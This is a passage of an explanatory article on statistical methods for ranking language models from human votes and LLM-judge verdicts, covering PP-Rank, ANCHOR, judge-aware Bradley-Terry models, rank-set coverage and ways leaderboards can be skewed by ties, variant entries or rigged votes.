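Without human votes, a user would not know whether their judge was more like Flash-Lite or Luna. Checking with a second judge helps only a little. Luna's judgments gave a significant conclusion for 14 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions were right. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku's judgments also gave, 7 of 8 were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion. They recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. They had also planned to test prediction-powered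 inference but did not do so.

### Can several judges replace the human labels?

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, try to identify the good judges without any human labels. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j))))

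Here s(i) is model i's quality score, which is the same for every judge, and γ(k) is how sensitive judge k is to differences in quality. A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random, and its verdicts have little influence on the ranking. The method estimates all the scores and sensitivities together from the judges' verdicts. In one group of eight judges, the highest γ was 3.51 and the lowest was 0.05.

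Ten model judges closely matched the human ranking of 20 models from Chatbot Arena, including all 12 in the experiment by Chatzi and colleagues. The Spearman correlation was 0.9955, which three swaps between neighbours in a ranking of 20 would also give. Weighting all judges equally gave 0.9699. The order at the top remained uncertain, because GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude v1 scored 0.725, with almost identical confidence intervals.

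But the method estimates the ranking the judges share, which is not the same as human preference. Xu and colleagues say that γ measures a judge's sensitivity relative to that shared ranking, not its correctness. Suppose nine judges overrate long answers and a tenth's verdicts match people's. The shared scores will favor long answers, and the method will tend to give the tenth judge a low weight because its verdicts differ from the others'.

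Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent after accounting for quality and sensitivity, and they leave shared biases to future work. Han and Kim found that three cheap judges all disagreed with the human voter in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of this gap may come from voters with unusual tastes, since each comparison had only one vote. The three judges all reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of models with a significant human preference, where individual tastes average out.

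The confidence intervals have the same limitation. In simulations, they covered the true scores about 95% of the time, but Xu and colleagues generated the data from their own model, so the "true" scores were by definition the ones that the judges shared. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model did worse as the number of comparisons grew, and they warn that more data can make such a ranking "more confidently wrong". Their own method would have the same problem if all the judges shared a bias.

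Statistical analysis of the judges' verdicts alone cannot guarantee a ranking that matches people's preferences. Two populations could have different preferences while the judges' verdicts stayed the same, and a method that uses only those verdicts must give both populations the same ranking. Sargent and colleagues prove a related limit for their own method, which always needs some human sampling, however good the judge is.

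Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has the closest thing to a working replacement for new human votes. Its AutoEval system, described in July 2026, uses a model trained on millions of human votes to predict how people would vote on a new model. Arena reports that the system predicts preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. In a test on models released after the training data ended, its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later human results.

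AutoEval can rank a new model in under an hour, before anyone has voted on it. But AutoEval learned from human votes, and it still uses live human votes for the other models on the leaderboard. Arena labels AutoEval's scores as automatic and updates them once enough people have voted.

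## Where does the guarantee stop, and what have later methods added?

The coverage guarantee from Chatzi and colleagues at MPI-SWS depends on a large human sample, honest voters, and comparisons drawn independently from fixed distributions. Every ranked model must also appear in both the large set and the shared set. Real platforms often break these conditions, and later papers have tried to relax some of them.

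### Small human samples

Theorem 4.1 holds in the limit as the human sample grows, so it does not guarantee coverage with 990 comparisons or with 66, the smallest number in the paper's experiments. With 66 comparisons and 12 models, each model appears only 11 times. A weak model that people prefer 10% of the time would have a 31% chance of losing all 11. The human-only method would then estimate zero variance for that model's win rate and treat the rate as exactly known.

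Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, give a guarantee that holds at any sample size, though not for data that include a model judge. They treat the data as true values plus random noise. In their simplest example, the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution with a known spread σ, and

true mean = sample mean − (σ/√n) × u

where u is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Anyone who knew u for every group could subtract the noise and read off the true ranking. We don't know u, but we do know its distribution. The method therefore takes a region that contains the noise with 95% probability, subtracts every possible noise value in it, and keeps all the rankings that result. The real noise falls in the region 95% of the time, so the set contains the true ranking at least that often.

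This method works only if a computer can simulate the noise. Chandra and Xie apply it to football results and to the Plackett-Luce model, in which people choose the best item from a small set. With two items per set, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry, so the method could suit human pairwise comparisons.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, is a simpler option for human-only rank sets. In the design of the main experiment by Chatzi and colleagues, each of the 12 models has 165 human comparisons. The inequality then gives every win rate a margin of 14 percentage points, with at least 95% probability for all 12 at once, so it can separate two models when their win rates differ by more than 27 points. The correct ellipsoid needs a difference of about 25 points but is valid only in large samples. A guarantee for any sample size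 would therefore have required only a slightly larger difference.

The combined method would lose more, because Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of the values being averaged. This method subtracts the human verdict from λ times the judge's verdict and averages the differences, which can be anywhere from −1 to λ.

### Platforms that choose pairs from past votes

Public platforms compare some pairs of models more often than others. They may concentrate on models with similar scores to determine their order, new models to rank them quickly, or the best models to keep visitors happy.

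If half of a model's rivals are strong, and it wins 50% of its comparisons with them and 90% with the weak ones, its win rate averages 70% across its rivals. But if the platform matches it with strong rivals nine times out of ten, it will win only 54% of its comparisons, and more votes won't correct the error. Chatzi and colleagues avoided this by drawing the same number of comparisons for each pair, but that wastes votes. It also leaves a subtler bias, which arises when a platform stops showing a pair after one model has a few unlucky losses, because no later votes arrive to average them out.

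PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues published in November 2026, corrects for the platform's choices. Whenever the platform shows a pair, it has to record the probability π with which it chose that pair. Suppose it collects T human votes and also has the judge's verdicts on a separate set of prompts. Apart from a scaling factor close to 1, the estimated probability that the first model in a pair beats the second is

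λ × (the judge's average on the separate prompts) + (1/T) × (sum of (Y − λf)/π over the votes on that pair)

Here Y is the human verdict and f is the judge's prediction for the same comparison. A vote on a pair that the platform had a 1% chance of showing counts 100 times, to make up for the many times the platform showed other pairs. PP-Rank can estimate win rates or Bradley-Terry scores this way.

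Large weights make the estimate noisier. PP-Rank therefore allows a separate λ for each pair, so it can rely more on the judge for pairs with few votes or an accurate judge. The estimate for an individual model can still get worse, as it can with a single λ.

PP-Rank also replaces the overcautious ellipsoid. It repeatedly simulates errors for all the models together, finds the largest standardised error in the difference between any two models each time, and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as its multiplier. For 12 equally precise scores, the multiplier is about 3.27, compared with 4.59 for the ellipsoid, so PP-Rank would need about half as many comparisons to separate the same pair.

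Sargent and colleagues also prove that if a platform gradually stops asking people about a pair, so that the probability of showing it falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of the pair's win probability can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T. The estimate may still converge, but more slowly. The theorem covers pairs for which the prompt doesn't help predict which model a person will prefer. It would not hold if a judge predicted every individual vote correctly, but people are too unpredictable for that.

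The main experiment ranked ten models using 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts evaluated only by the judge. Each of the 45 differences between models has an interval that should contain the true difference 90% of the time, and the table shows the lowest coverage among them. The experiment applied PPI++, the approach Chatzi and colleagues use, to Bradley-Terry scores rather than to their rank sets.

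| How the platform chose pairs | Votes alone, unweighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Mostly models with similar scores | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

PPI++ did worse than the votes alone, probably because the judge covered all pairs evenly while the votes did not, so the judge's bias no longer cancelled out. PPI++ did well under the 2024 rule, which spread votes almost evenly across pairs.

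When the platform concentrated on the top five models, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error by 36% compared with properly weighted votes alone, but it narrowed the rank sets by only 10%, from an average width of 2.07 to 1.87.

The gains with real voters would probably be smaller. The simulated votes were based on another language model's scores. The answer with the higher score won, and close scores counted as a tie. These votes had no misclicks or changes of mind, so they were easier to predict than a person's. The experiment also used a single λ for all pairs, so we can't tell how much the separate weights would help.

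Sargent and colleagues report savings of up to 53% on the cost of running the ranked models. They tested PP-Rank on four artificial models with realistic prices, from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. PP-Rank showed the expensive models less often and kept about the same precision with the same number of human votes, 5,000. It saved 53% when the judge's predictions equaled the exact probability of each preference, and 14% when their correlation with those probabilities was 0.71.

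### Models without any human votes

A new model has no human comparisons on the day of its release, so the MPI-SWS method can't rank it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose ANCHOR for this case in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. ANCHOR estimates how LLM judges differ from people on older models, then corrects for the same difference on the new one.

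ANCHOR first computes Bradley-Terry scores for the older models from human votes. It then assumes that a judge prefers model i's answer to model j's with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−[c(θ(i) − θ(j)) + b(i) − b(j)]))

In this formula, θ now stands for a model's human score instead of its win rate, c is the judge's sensitivity to differences in human scores, and b is the judge's bias towards an answer based on features such as length and formatting. ANCHOR estimates c and b for each judge from comparisons of older models, then finds the θ for the new model that best fits the judges' verdicts on it. A final step corrects for errors in the earlier estimates.

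Suppose a judge prefers the new model's answers to an older model's 65% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.62. If 0.40 of that comes from a bias towards longer answers and c is 0.8, the difference in human scores is the remaining 0.22 divided by 0.8, or about 0.27. ANCHOR would then predict that people prefer the new model 57% of the time.

This requires much stronger assumptions than the MPI-SWS method:

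- Human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they can't be circular.
- Each judge treats the new model as it treated the older ones.
- The recorded features capture all of the judge's bias.
- The new model's answers have features similar to those of earlier answers.

The third assumption looks doubtful, since Han and Kim found that two Claude judges favoured Anthropic's models more than voters did. If length and formatting don't explain that preference, ANCHOR will count it as quality. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, failing to account for a preference about length put new models in the wrong positions, even though their estimated scores stayed in roughly the right order.

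ANCHOR also has to separate bias from quality, which is difficult if better models tend to write longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this problem in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. Length correlated with the human score at 0.79, and correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. ANCHOR is less prone to this error because it fixes the older models' scores from human votes before it estimates the bias.

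More judge comparisons can't make up for a small number of human votes on the older models, because only human votes can set the scale of the human scores. If every human score doubled and every judge's sensitivity halved, the judges' verdicts would look the same.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 models from Chatbot Arena. They hid the human votes on one model at a time and used seven judges to place it among the other 19. ANCHOR was off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for an adaptation of the MPI-SWS method. That is a good result for a model with no votes, but the MPI-SWS method was not designed for this task, so the test doesn't show which method is better once votes exist.

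The confidence intervals did less well. ANCHOR's 95% intervals contained the score based on human votes for only 14 of the 20 models, when about 19 would be expected. Some of the misses may come from error in the human scores, which the intervals ignore. But ANCHOR's typical error was 0.182, about half the average width of an interval. The intervals would have to be about twice as wide to contain 95% of errors that size.

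### How many human votes can a judge save?

With the best λ and unlimited judge comparisons, the combined method reduces the number of human comparisons needed for the same precision by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's.

Cohen's kappa is close to this correlation when the judge and people give each verdict about equally often. The best judges in Han and Kim's study had a kappa of 0.30, which implies a saving of about 9%. Claude Opus 5.5, with 0.20, would save 4%. On MT-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of about 0.48, the saving would be 23%.

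Even an ideal judge that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each answer couldn't predict every individual vote. The largest share of human votes it could save equals the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same comparison. In the data of Dubois and colleagues, people agreed 66% of the time. If both verdicts are equally common, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, so no judge could save more than about a third of the votes.

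*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit for a different task, scoring models on questions with correct answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Suppose the model and the judge each get 1% of the answers wrong, on different questions. They disagree on 2% of the questions, and the judge is wrong in half of those cases. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks is then just under one half. A more accurate judge could save more labels, but one may not exist for the newest and best models.

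Savings of this size are too small to make vague rankings precise. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank set of 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible positions each. A judge that saved 9% of the votes would make the confidence intervals about 5% narrower, while halving their width would take four times as many votes.

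A single ranking does not show this uncertainty. Chatzi and colleagues say the rankings from ARES, an evaluation tool by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, have no coverage guarantee. Boyeau and colleagues published Bradley-Terry scores with confidence intervals, but Chatzi and colleagues argue that the intervals overlapped so much that rank sets would have been uninformative.

This is probably right. For two independent, equally precise scores, ordinary 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by 3.9 times the standard error of either one. With 12 models, even PP-Rank's less cautious test would need a difference of 4.6 times that standard error. But wide rank sets would have fairly described what the data could show.

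### Is the win rate the right target?

A rank set can cover the true ranking by win rate and still mislead someone who wanted to know something else.

How ties are counted can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30%, while another wins 45%, ties 5% and loses 50%. The second model has the higher win rate. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which would put the first model ahead, 50% to 47.5%.

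A developer might also improve a model's position by entering weaker versions of it. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, and B's developer enters four variants of B with small mistakes added. People prefer A to each variant 55% of the time but prefer B to each variant 65% of the time, because the mistakes stand out when the answers are otherwise alike. B's win rate rises from 45% to 61% and passes A's, which stays at 55%. B couldn't pass A this way if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, but the win rate is meant for cases where they don't.

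Votes can be dishonest too. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Adding a judge doesn't reduce the influence of such votes, because the combined method treats human verdicts as the truth. With 165 human comparisons per model and a fixed λ, changing one loss to a win raises a model's estimated win rate by 0.6 percentage points, however many judge comparisons there are.

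Even when votes are honest, the top of a ranking can depend on very few of them. When Huang and colleagues removed two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena data, two preview versions of GPT-4 swapped places at the top. In both votes, the same one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

| Data | Verdicts removed to change first place | Share |
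|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two models were nearly tied, and good rank sets would have included first place for both. But Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where one model ranked first alone, even after allowing for sampling error, and no longer did once a few votes were removed.

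Chatbot Arena's visitors also choose their own prompts, so the ranking may not apply to a hospital or law firm that asks different questions. Chatzi and colleagues add that accuracy, fairness, bias and toxicity may matter more than preference when the stakes are high. Even Arena's mathematics leaderboard is based on preference, so a visitor who can't check a proof may vote for an incorrect one.
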